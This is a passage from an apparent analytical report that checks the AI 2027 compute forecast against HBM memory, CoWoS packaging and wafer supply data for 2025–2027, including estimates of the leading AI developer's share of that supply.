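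Micron, the smallest of the three, gives the most information about the market. By its September 2026 call, customers had committed to buy more than 75 percent of what Micron will make in 2027. Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than demand for ordinary DRAM until 2028. But on its June 2026 call, it said it was keeping its share of the HBM market in line with its share of DRAM as a whole, to balance the needs of different customers. Samsung has the same goal and believes it got there in the third quarter.

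Micron also expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Its new plants will do little to ease the shortage for chips delivered in 2027. A plant in Singapore that assembles and tests HBM is due to contribute from 2027, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), but it doesn't make DRAM wafers. MarketBeat (2025) reports that a new DRAM plant in Idaho will produce its first wafers in mid-2027, earlier than Micron had planned. Micron would then have only a few months to make wafers there, get customers' approval and have the dies stacked before the early-November cut-off for packaging.

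Micron's capital spending shows the same delay. In December 2025 it budgeted about $20 billion for all of fiscal 2026. It now expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, with most of the increase going into buildings.

### Estimating supply in gigabytes

The most reliable starting point is Micron's estimate of the 2025 HBM market, about $35 billion. To convert that to gigabytes, we need a price per GB. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200, which has 141 GB of HBM, cost $3,480. In another Epoch AI analysis, memory's share of component spending on AI chips rises from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. If those shares apply to the H200, its memory cost $1,810 to $2,190, or about $13 to $15.50 per GB.

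$35 billion ÷ $15.50 = 2.3 billion GB

$35 billion ÷ $13 = 2.7 billion GB

Micron's forecast of 40 percent annual growth implies a $49 billion market in 2026. Micron made that forecast in December 2025, after agreeing on prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply, so it had a good idea of that year's prices. HBM4 sells for more than earlier generations, so $13 to $17 per GB is a reasonable price range, which implies a volume of 2.9 to 3.8 billion GB.

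TrendForce provides a separate estimate in physical units. In May 2025, it forecast that HBM shipments would exceed 30 billion gigabits (3.75 billion GB) in 2026, which is near the top of the range. The two methods agree fairly well, though the forecast is weaker evidence than a recent count would be because TrendForce made it more than a year before the 2026 shortage reached its height.

Expected price increases make market value a poor guide to how much memory will ship in 2027. In May 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* forecast that contract prices for 2027 would rise severalfold. If the price triples while shipments grow by 55 percent, the market would be worth $49 billion × 3 × 1.55, or about $230 billion, more than double the $100 billion that Micron had forecast for 2028. Dividing that value by the 2025 price of $14 per GB would give 16 billion GB, three times the amount actually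 shipped.

Competition for wafers explains much of the increase. In mid-2026, HBM was selling at close to the same price per bit as ordinary DRAM, even though it cost about three times as much to make, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). At that price, a wafer of HBM earns only about a third as much as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so a manufacturer loses money by converting a line to HBM. HBM prices would have to triple to make the two equally attractive. Micron and SK Hynix both expect the gap in profitability to narrow in 2027. *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) attributes Micron's expectation to the sharp rise in HBM prices. Higher prices give manufacturers a reason to move wafers from phones and computers to AI.

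TrendForce's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*, from August 2026, forecasts that HBM shipments will grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027 and still fall short of demand. This growth rate is in bits, so it avoids the problem with prices.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM shipped in the calendar year | 2.3–2.7 billion GB | 2.9–3.8 billion GB | 4.4–6.1 billion GB |
| HBM for accelerators delivered that year | – | 2.8–3.6 billion GB | 4.1–5.7 billion GB |
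| Equivalent in 36 GB stacks | – | 78–100 million | 114–158 million |

The middle row uses the same eight-week lag as for CoWoS. Epoch AI's range for memory extends to 16 weeks, and a lag that long would lower the 2027 figures by roughly another 7 percent.

HBM is harder to check against plant capacity than logic or packaging, because none of the three companies publishes how many wafers it uses for HBM. At 1,060 GB per wafer, shipments of 2.9 to 3.8 billion GB in 2026 require 230,000 to 300,000 wafers a month, and the 2027 range requires 340,000 to 480,000. The three companies would therefore have to devote roughly 150,000 more wafers a month to HBM in 2027 than in 2026. M15X can supply some of these, but most new plants will open too late, so much of the rest has to come from lines that now make ordinary DRAM. TrendForce says the overall DRAM shortage limits how many wafers manufacturers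 can assign to HBM, so the lower half of the 2027 range deserves at least as much weight as the upper half.

### Does the supply cover the forecast?

Nearly all HBM now goes to AI accelerators, so, unlike with CoWoS, there is no need to subtract a large share for other products.

| Case | Memory needed | Share of low supply estimate | Share of high supply estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 reference case, all B200 | 2.02 billion GB | 72% | 56% |
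| 2026 reference case, 80% B300 | 2.83 billion GB | 101% | 79% |
| 2027 reference case | 3.03 billion GB | 74% | 53% |
| 2027 area route | 3.79 billion GB | 92% | 66% |
| 2027 high-count case | 4.55 billion GB | 111% | 80% |
| 2027 reference case, 768 GB per package | 8.08 billion GB | 197% | 142% |

In the reference case, memory is tighter in 2026 than in 2027. Ten million Blackwells would use 79 to 101 percent of the HBM available for 2026 deliveries, compared with 60 percent of CoWoS output and at most 30 percent of N5 wafers. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, of which about $1.4 billion was HBM for AI chips under Epoch AI's median assumptions. That is about 0.1 billion GB of HBM, or 4 percent of the year's requirement, so it could cover only a small shortfall.

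Even the low supply estimate easily covers the 2027 reference case, because supply grows by half while the number of packages and the memory in each stay almost the same. The high-count case can be met only if supply is well above the low estimate. At 768 GB per package, even 10 million packages would need far more HBM than the three companies are likely to make.

The memory shortage has made Nvidia reconsider its original plans for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, due in the second half of 2027. Nvidia had announced up to 1 terabyte of HBM4E for each chip. If it went ahead with that, the average could still rise. Replacing a tenth of the Rubins in the reference case with such chips would add about 0.7 billion GB, an increase of a quarter.

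### The move from 12-high to 8-high stacks

Nvidia has reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for more 8-high HBM4 for Rubin, for reasons including heat, packaging yields and memory availability (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). A later article, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026), describes a similar change for Rubin Ultra, for which Nvidia had planned 12-high stacks.

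Nvidia has tested Rubin Ultra samples with as little as 192 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. 권, citing the technology publication The Information, also mentions samples with 256 GB. Both sizes match eight stacks of eight dies, with 3 GB dies for 192 GB and 4 GB dies for 256 GB. In August, TrendForce said Nvidia had not yet chosen a design.

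Lower stacks let Nvidia build more accelerators from the same amount of DRAM. Two 12-high stacks contain 24 dies, and so do three 8-high stacks. A Rubin with eight 12-high stacks uses 96 dies, while one with eight 8-high stacks uses 64, so the dies for 10 million of the larger version are enough for 15 million of the smaller one. In gigabytes,

10 million × 288 GB = 15 million × 192 GB = 2.88 billion GB.

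The high-count case with 8-high stacks therefore needs no more memory than the reference case with 12-high stacks. A partial switch would also be enough. At the low estimate of 2027 supply, Nvidia and its competitors could make 13.5 million packages with 288 GB each, or 15 million if about 30 percent of them had 192 GB instead.

SK Hynix gave essentially this explanation on its October call, without naming the customer. Its supply plan allows for a change from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E, and it expects HBM4E's higher capacity per die to make up for much of the reduction. It is still shipping 12-high HBM4 on the agreed schedule.

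SK Hynix has an interest in reassuring investors that stacks with fewer layers won't hurt its sales, but Nvidia's behaviour supports SK Hynix's account. According to TrendForce, Nvidia's main goal for Rubin Ultra is faster data connections, and its secondary goal is to ship more GPUs. The number of layers determines a stack's capacity, while its speed comes from the HBM generation and the design of the connections, so Nvidia can remove layers without slowing each stack. Removing layers also doesn't change the package's value in H100e, because that measure counts only arithmetic.

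With less memory per chip, a company that runs very large models would get less useful work from each H100e, even though the forecast's total would be higher. Dean calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 5 terabytes. Holding it requires at least 18 Rubins with 288 GB each or 27 with 192 GB, not counting memory for the conversations the model is processing.

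More packages also require more base dies and more CoWoS packaging capacity. Each stack needs one base die whatever its height, so 15 million packages need about 126 million base dies. At about 400 good dies per wafer, that would take more than 300,000 logic wafers, with production split between TSMC and Samsung. For HBM4, SK Hynix and Samsung are moving base dies to foundry processes, and Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre line. If 1.4 million CoWoS wafers are available for accelerators in 2027 and each holds 12 Rubin packages, TSMC can produce about 16 million packages. Beyond that point, reducing the memory per chip further would not increase output.

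The shortage affects products other than Rubin too. TrendForce reports that some cloud companies are considering less HBM for their next in-house chips, and that Nvidia has halved the ordinary memory on modules for its Vera Rubin boards. Designers across the industry are keeping up the number of accelerators by using less memory. A forecast that multiplies planned packages by planned memory would therefore overstate how much the shortage reduces computing power.

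### Testing Dean's memory argument

Dean reached 1.65 for memory the same way as for packaging, by assuming production would double each year and dividing by 1.2, here because taller stacks are harder to make. HBM production lines had reportedly expanded 2.5-fold in 2024.

Doubling was about right for 2025, when the HBM market grew 1.94-fold, from $18 billion to $35 billion, according to Micron figures cited by Epoch AI. At $14 per GB, the 2024 market was about 1.3 billion GB. Growth from there to between 4.4 and 6.1 billion GB in 2027 averages 1.5 to 1.7 times a year. These figures are for finished memory and already include any losses from production difficulty, so the comparable figure is Dean's estimate of 1.65, which is near the top of the range. SK Hynix's projection of 1.6, which Dean thought too cautious, is closer to the middle.

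Dean's reason for the reduction has held up less well. He expected manufacturers to move from 8-high to 12-high and then 16-high stacks, but by 2026 Nvidia was asking for more 8-high ones. Taller stacks also reduce output only slightly in the wafer example above, where going from 8 to 16 layers lowers the memory per wafer by 8 percent. The larger dies that Samsung describes matter more. If HBM4E dies were a fifth larger, a wafer would hold about 17 percent fewer of them, a factor of 1.2 in one generation. Dies with 4 GB instead of 3 would more than make up for that.

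Chip area can grow as fast as the supply of gigabytes only if the amount of memory per unit of silicon stays constant. An H100 has 80 GB for one die, while a Rubin has 288 GB for two dies of about that size, or 144 GB each. Memory per unit of silicon therefore rises 1.8-fold in the three years from the H100 to Rubin, and the chip area that HBM can support grows only 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year. If the starting point is instead the H200, which already had 141 GB per die, memory per unit of silicon hardly changes, and chip area can grow almost as fast as gigabytes. Nvidia sold both chips in 2024, so the right growth rate for chip area is somewhere in between, probably below 1.65-fold a year.

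The forecast can still reach its total because AI chips used only part of the HBM made in 2024. The four big designers took about two thirds of it that year and about 90 percent in 2025, so their supply grew faster than the market. They can't repeat that gain, but they now start from a higher level than Dean's growth rate requires. Dean's table has 25 million H100-sized units for 2027. Built as Rubins with 12-high stacks, they would need 3.79 billion GB of HBM, which is below the low supply estimate of 4.1 billion GB.

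## Checking the method and the forecast against chips made in 2025 and 2026

The forecast's first two years are nearly over, so we can compare it with the chips that companies have sold. We can also use those sales to test the formulas for logic wafers, packaging and memory, because Epoch AI has estimated how much of each went into AI chips in 2025.

### The stock at the end of 2025

Dean projected a stock of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales up to that date at about 20 million. Dean's stock counts delivered chips, so sales are the fairest comparison, and they show that the forecast was about 10 percent too low. About 16 million H100e were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The higher figure is more likely, because the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025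 that installation took about three months, and in late 2025 that it took only weeks.

Most designers don't publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes each quarter's revenue from computing products, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and then divides by an estimated price. It assumes $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a B300. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia had $11 billion in Blackwell revenue, which implies about 300,000 chips. For Google, Epoch AI estimates Google's payments to Broadcom and a price per TPU based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies on the company's statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.

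Nvidia's chips make up the largest part of the total, and they can be checked against figures from its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's numbers would raise the world total by only about 0.9 million H100e. Amazon's disclosure led to a larger correction in percentage terms. Epoch AI had first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mostly from evidence about data centres, and lowering that estimate removed about 0.7 million H100e. Errors of this size don't change the comparison with Dean much.

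The unit of measurement doesn't explain the gap either, because Epoch AI's 8-bit measure gives the same result as Dean's for nearly every chip before Rubin. The gap comes from the number of chips and is made up of several larger differences.

| Million H100e | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2023 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Added in 2024 | 5 | 5 |
| Added in 2025 | 11 | 13 |
| Retired in 2024 and 2025 | 2 | not counted |
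| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 | 20 |

The first two rows of the Epoch AI column are sums of the quarterly estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The third follows from Epoch AI's later finding that the stock tripled in 2025.

Dean's starting stock looks too high. It includes 2 million H100e from before 2023, equivalent to more than 6 million A100s, the standard AI chip of the time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022. That estimate excludes earlier sales, but Nvidia had been shipping the A100 for only a year and a half before 2022, so those sales are unlikely to make up the difference. Dean then subtracted 2 million H100e for retirements, which removed most of the excess. The remaining error is roughly the 2 million H100e by which he underestimated production in 2025.

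### Where the stock is heading in 2026

To reach the forecast's stock of 40 million H100e by the end of 2026, designers have to deliver 20 million that year, about 1.5 times as many as in 2025.

Epoch AI's latest figures show faster growth than that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. If the stock grew 2.6-fold over the whole of 2026, it would reach 52 million.

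| Assumption for 2026 | Added in 2026 | Stock at year end |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries are 2.5 times those of 2025 | 33 million | 53 million |
| Deliveries grow from the fourth-quarter 2025 level at a rate of 2.5-fold a year | 29 million | 49 million |
| HBM supply sets the limit | 25–32 million | 45–52 million |
| Deliveries stay at the fourth-quarter 2025 level | 16 million | 36 million |

The fourth-quarter level is about 4 million H100e, the difference between the 20 million sold by the end of December and the 16 million sold by the end of September. The HBM row is based on the previous section's 2026 supply estimate and the assumption that memory per package equals the average for a Blackwell mix with 80 percent B300s.

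Only the last row falls short of 40 million, and deliveries have not stayed flat. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped to Google doubled between Broadcom's second and third fiscal quarters of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of chips rose by only 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones. Broadcom expected its AI chip revenue to rise another 30 percent in the following quarter, to $21.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

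Spending on servers provides a rough cross-check. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), a release from the market research firm IDC, puts revenue from GPU servers at $87.4 billion for that quarter. Reported prices for racks of B300s work out at $42,000 to $55,000 per chip, so the revenue corresponds to 1.6 to 2.1 million Blackwells, or 4 to 5.2 million H100e. TPUs and Trainiums add about 2 million H100e, for a total of 6 to 7 million in one quarter. The true number could be somewhat lower, because this treats every GPU server as a Blackwell server and prices may have risen with the cost of memory. But even at 5 million H100e a quarter, the stock would reach 40 million by the end of December.

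Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed since 2024, though the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. Because HBM was in such short supply in 2026, the lower rows of the table are more plausible than the first. A stock of 45 to 50 million at the end of 2026 seems most likely, an eighth to a quarter more than Dean projected.

### Running Nvidia's 2025 chips through the formulas

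To test the formulas from the last three sections, we need a list of the packages that used wafers and memory in 2025. This list differs from the list of chips sold that year because some chips sold in January and February were packaged in 2024, and many packaged in 2025 were still unsold in December.

Nvidia is the best test case because the main specifications of its chips are public and it used about two thirds of the CoWoS wafers that went to the four big designers. The table gives approximate chip counts in millions.

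| | Sold in 2025 | Packaged in 2024 | Packaged in 2025 but not sold | Total packaged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| B300 | 1.4 | – | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| H100 and H200 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| H20 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The sales figures through October come from Epoch AI. For November and December, the table adds an estimated 0.7 million Blackwells, assuming Nvidia supplied its usual share of the world's new computing power, a little over 60 percent.

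The estimate of unsold Blackwells is based on Nvidia's accounts. In January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods and $8.8 billion of unfinished goods, both valued at production cost. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of this inventory to AI chips and assumes that about 70 percent of the unfinished chips had already reached packaging. After subtracting the H200s in stock, the remaining inventory amounts to about 1.5 million Blackwells, at production costs of roughly $6,400 per B200 and $7,800 per B300. The other unsold chips are the H200s that Nvidia still held and the H20s that it wrote off, apart from those it had packaged in 2024.

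For packaging, the formula uses 16 Blackwells or 28 Hoppers per wafer and a yield of 95 percent:

4.2 million ÷ (16 × 0.95) + 1.6 million ÷ (28 × 0.95) = 0.34 million CoWoS wafers

| Nvidia's use | Formulas | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 183,000 | 187,000 | −2% |
| CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 335,000 | 377,000 | −11% |
| Logic wafers, 2025 | 268,000 | 283,000 | −5% |
| HBM, 2025 | $20 billion | $24.3 billion | −18% |

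Agreement between the two columns tests the yields, the number of packages per wafer and the memory price. It does not show that Nvidia sold that many chips, because both columns depend on Epoch AI's sales estimates. Outside evidence also supports the CoWoS column. The bank JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to both figures for that year.

The CoWoS result for 2024, when most of Nvidia's chips were Hoppers, is almost exact, which suggests that the larger miss in 2025 comes from the assumption about Blackwell. With 14 Blackwells per wafer instead of 16, the formula gives 375,000 wafers and the gap disappears. Alternatively, the estimate of unfinished chips may be too low. At 14 per wafer, the reference case for 2026 would need 0.75 million CoWoS wafers instead of 0.66 million, which is still within the 1.09 million available.

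The logic result uses middle yields and includes about 0.4 million Blackwells that had not yet reached packaging. High yields would give only 214,000 wafers, and Dean's 28 good dies per wafer would give 380,000, about a third too many. Middle yields therefore fit Blackwell better than the high yields that seemed likely earlier.

The largest miss is in memory. The chips in the list contain about 1.3 billion GB of HBM, allowing for packaging losses. That costs $18.5 billion at $14 per GB, and Nvidia held another $1.4 billion of unused HBM. To match Epoch AI's $24.3 billion, the average price would have to be about $17.40 per GB, which is within Epoch AI's range of $10 to $20 for HBM. At that price, the whole 2025 HBM market of $35 billion would have been only 2 billion GB, less than the previous section's 2.3 to 2.7 billion. The low estimate of HBM supply for 2026 already assumes $17 per GB,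 so this result favours that estimate and a stock nearer 45 million than 50 million at the end of 2026.

Google and Amazon don't publish their die sizes, so the same test isn't possible for them. But we can test the shortcut behind the reference case, which treats all computing power as if Blackwell-class packages supplied it. The four big designers sold about 12.8 million H100e in 2025, a total that excludes roughly half a million from Huawei. That is as much computing power as 5.1 million Blackwells provide, which would need 0.34 million CoWoS wafers. The four companies used about 0.56 million, so the shortcut underestimates their wafer use by about 40 percent.

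Roughly 0.09 million of the missing wafers went into Nvidia chips that were unsold or unfinished. Another 0.09 million reflects older or smaller chips, such as Hoppers and Trainiums, that supply less computing power per wafer than Blackwell. The remaining 0.04 million is the formula's own error. The shortcut should do better in 2026, when Nvidia sells few Hoppers and Google's main chip is about as powerful as a B200. It would still miss any chips that companies make but don't sell that year. In 2025, about 40 percent of the silicon that Nvidia packaged was still unfinished or in stock at year-end, or had been written off.

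### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

In 2025, the four designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, 90 percent of the world's HBM by value and 10 percent of advanced logic wafers. In 2024, they used 66 percent of HBM and 7 percent of logic. Nvidia alone used 59 percent of CoWoS and 69 percent of HBM in 2025. TrendForce separately estimates Nvidia's HBM share at 68 percent.

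An alternative calculation by Epoch AI gives 12 percent for logic and over 90 percent for CoWoS. It assumes that TSMC makes the logic wafer 16 weeks before the sale instead of 10, so it compares the chips with an earlier, smaller supply. In both calculations, logic is far from scarce for AI chips. Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than the four designers combined.

The yearly averages hide a change in which input was scarcest.

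| Share used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 98% | 99% | 83% | 86% | 84% |
| HBM, by value | 64% | 85% | about 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Size of HBM market | $7.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $7.9 billion | $9.5 billion | $11.2 billion |

(The HBM share for the second quarter is inferred from the other quarters and the total for the year.)

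Packaging limited AI chip production in the winter of 2024–25, when AI chips used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. Their share fell in the spring because TSMC opened new lines faster than the four companies' demand grew. The share averaged 84 percent, but not all of the remaining 16 percent was spare, because some of it went to other customers. Reports from mid-2025 also described spare capacity for the older type of CoWoS while the type that Blackwell needs was still short.

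HBM became scarce in two steps. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers other than the four designers bought about $2.65 billion of it. Much of that went to Chinese companies stockpiling before US export controls took effect at the end of December. In the next quarter, those other buyers bought only $0.94 billion, while the four designers' purchases rose from about $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion. The designers' share therefore rose from 64 to 85 percent mostly because Chinese companies bought much less.

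The second step came from the designers, whose HBM purchases almost doubled to $10.9 billion by the fourth quarter. Nvidia was selling more chips, and by the fourth quarter most of them were B300s, which have 50% more memory than B200s. If every B300 Nvidia packaged in 2025 had been a B200, it would have needed about $3.6 billion less HBM, equal to a tenth of that year's world market.

Single quarters are less reliable than the yearly totals. Epoch AI infers the HBM market in each quarter from one supplier's revenue and estimated market share, and Epoch's fourth-quarter figure depends on how it interprets Nvidia's inventory. However, the direction of the quarterly figures agrees with what the companies said at the time. TSMC described CoWoS as sold out through 2025, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year.

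The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

Dean was therefore right that packaging and memory, not logic, would limit production in 2025. But he gave both the same growth rate, so his forecast didn't show one constraint easing while the other tightened.

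### Did the forecast get the total right for the right reasons?

We can now estimate both factors in Dean's production figures, chip area and efficiency. In 2025 Nvidia sold chips containing about 7 million large dies. The other three designers' share of logic wafers suggests they added about 3 million H100-sized units, for a total of 10 million. Dividing 12.8 million H100e by 10 million units gives an efficiency of just under 1.3. The estimates for 2024 use the same method, and those for 2026 assume Blackwell's efficiency is typical.

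| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area, Dean | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million |
| Chip area, from sales | 5.3 million | about 10 million | 20–24 million |
| Efficiency, Dean | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| Efficiency, from sales | 0.93 | 1.2–1.3 | about 1.25 |
| Production, Dean | 5 million H100e | 11 million H100e | 25 million H100e |
| Production, from sales | 5 million H100e | 13 million H100e | 25–30 million H100e |

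For 2024, all three of Dean's figures were close. For 2025, his efficiency figure was about right, but his chip area figure was slightly too low, so his production figure was too low. His estimate of the 2025 stock was closer than his production figure because he had started with too many old chips.

In 2026 the errors do cancel, because Dean's efficiency estimate is about 30 percent too high for a year of mostly Blackwell chips and his estimate of chip area is 20 to 33 percent too low. Multiplying the two estimates gives a production figure at the lower end of the range implied by the sales data.

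This was partly luck, but the two errors are related. Blackwell's gain came mainly from its second die, so extra silicon accounted for more of the added performance than Dean expected. Chip area roughly doubled in both 2025 and 2026, while Dean forecast that it would grow about 1.65 times in 2025 and 1.8 times in 2026.

The AI 2027 compute forecast projects a chip area of 25 million units for 2027, which is now only 4 to 25 percent more than the likely figure for 2026. If chipmakers reach that area, whether they also produce 60 million H100e will depend mostly on Rubin's efficiency.

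## The leading developer's share of wafers, packages and memory

The events of *AI 2027* depend on how much computing power exists and how much of it a single company can use. In Dean's projection, the leading developer uses an average of 250,000 H100e in 2024, 1 million in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. Its quarterly averages for 2027 are 7, 9, 12 and 15 million.

Dean divides this growth into two factors. From early 2025 to December 2027, the world's stock grows about tenfold and the leader's share of it about fourfold, so the leader's stock grows 40-fold, from 500,000 H100e to 20 million.

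Dean's forecast puts the leader's final share at 15 to 20 percent in the summary but at 20 percent in the section on distribution, which uses OpenAI as its example of a leader. The share starts at 5 percent, so it grows fourfold only if it ends at 20 percent. Timing explains part of the difference. The figure of 15 million is an average for October to December 2027, when the stock averages about 90 million, so it corresponds to a share of 17 percent. If the leader's use keeps growing by 25 percent every three months, it reaches about 17 million on 31 December.

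### New hardware in 2027

Extending the quarterly path backwards puts the leader at about 6 million H100e at the start of 2027. It has to add 9 million to end the year with 15 million, or 14 million to end with 20 million. The calculations below assume it adds 12 million, a fifth of the forecast's production for the year.

12 million H100e ÷ 6 = 2 million Rubin-class packages

If each Rubin equals only 4 H100e, as in the high-count case, the leader needs 3 million Rubins. The table converts both numbers at middle yields, with 12 packages per CoWoS wafer and eight memory stacks per package.

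| Component | Needed for 2 million packages | Share of planned 2027 supply | Needed for 3 million packages | Share of planned 2027 supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 logic wafers | 100,000 | 3–5% | 150,000 | 5–7% |
| CoWoS wafers | 175,000 | 9% | 260,000 | 14% |
| HBM stacks, including losses | 17 million | 11–15% | 25 million | 16–22% |

In each case the leading developer takes a fifth of what the world needs to meet the forecast. Its share of planned supply is smaller for logic and packaging because TSMC plans to make more than the forecast requires. Memory supply is the tightest, and in the high-count case the leader could need more than a fifth of all the HBM made for that year's chips.

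These percentages assume that the leader can use a chip as soon as it arrives. If installation takes three months, chips in use at the end of December must arrive by the end of September, and TSMC must finish their logic wafers by about 22 July. In the forecast, factories deliver about 48 million H100e between October 2026 and September 2027, so the leader would need a quarter of them.

But the leader can also rent older chips from companies that no longer want them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for itself. For every million H100e rented this way, the leader needs about 170,000 fewer new Rubins.

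### The in-house inference chip

Dean's typical specialised chip for 2027, which the leader would design itself, has the silicon area of 60 H100s, the arithmetic performance of 100 H100s, and 17.8 terabytes of HBM. By the last quarter of 2027, the leader's automated research uses the equivalent of 10,000 of these chips, or 1 million H100e.

The logic silicon is easy to supply. Ten thousand units contain as much silicon as 600,000 H100s. Making them takes about 15,000 wafers at mid-range yields, which is less than 1 percent of planned N3 output.

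Memory is harder:

10,000 × 17,800 GB = 178 million GB

Including packaging losses, these chips use 3 to 5 percent of the 2027 HBM supply but provide less than 2 percent of that year's computing power.

The chip's specification is also inconsistent. Dean describes 360 stacks of 24 GB each, which add up to 8.6 terabytes, about half the stated total. Stacks of 48 GB, with twelve 4 GB dies, would give 17.3 terabytes, so the 24 GB figure is probably a mistake. Either way, ten thousand units need 3.6 million stacks, compared with 1.3 million for the equivalent Rubins.

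Each unit would also be hard to package, because its logic covers about 48,800 square millimetres, or 57 reticles, while TSMC's largest mass-produced interposer covers only 5.5 reticles. Dean avoids the interposer by placing the memory on top of the logic, where 360 stacks would just fit. But the largest square that fits in a wafer's usable area is only about 43,000 square millimetres, so a manufacturer would probably have to assemble each unit from several pieces.

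Dean put the manufacturing cost at about $400,000 per unit, most of it for memory. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that TrendForce now expects the average price of HBM to rise 121 percent in 2027. If the 2026 price of $13 to $17 per GB rises by that much, the memory alone would cost between $510,000 and $670,000 per unit. A leading developer that is short of memory would get far more arithmetic from Rubins, though the special chip would still run models faster.

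OpenAI is developing accelerators with Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* reports that TSMC may not be the only manufacturer of later versions. A second foundry would add logic wafers, but the chips would still need HBM from the same three suppliers.

### How much the leading developers use

At the end of 2025, no developer was far ahead of the others. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the last column compares them with the 20 million H100e sold by then.

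| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3% |

OpenAI's figure has the best support because the company disclosed its computers' power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to chips by dividing the added power among the models Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing 1,275 watts for each H100 and 1,833 for each B200, plus about 14 percent for other equipment. A second method, which starts from OpenAI's reported $16.3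 billion of cloud spending in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100e.

The estimate for Google DeepMind involves much more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e, but some were not yet installed, and others served cloud customers or ran advertising and search. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind used between a third and two thirds of the chips in operation. DeepMind could therefore have been the leader, with more computing power than OpenAI.

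Dean's path fits OpenAI well so far. If OpenAI's computing power grew at a steady rate during 2025, it averaged about 0.9 million H100e, and Dean had projected 1 million. The share is even closer, since Dean had the leader at 9 percent of the world's stock between July 2025 and February 2026. (OpenAI's share of the chips actually running was higher, at 10 to 15 percent.)

### OpenAI's plans for 2027

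In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that it expected to reach a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts, according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI interprets this as a forecast for 2027 and gives 12 GW as an example. It also cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026.

A gigawatt of Blackwells provides about 1.2 million H100e. If OpenAI adds 3.6 GW of them in 2026, it will have

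1.7 million + 3.6 × 1.2 million = about 6 million H100e

which is where Dean's path puts the leader at that date. For 2027, the result depends on Rubin. Dean expected each one to draw about 3.3 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's other equipment. The last 6.5 GW would then power 2 million Rubins, the same number as in the reference case for the leader.

| OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2027 | Rubin worth 4 H100e | Rubin worth 6 H100e |
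|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 12 million H100e | 14 million H100e |
| 12 GW | 14 million H100e | 18 million H100e |

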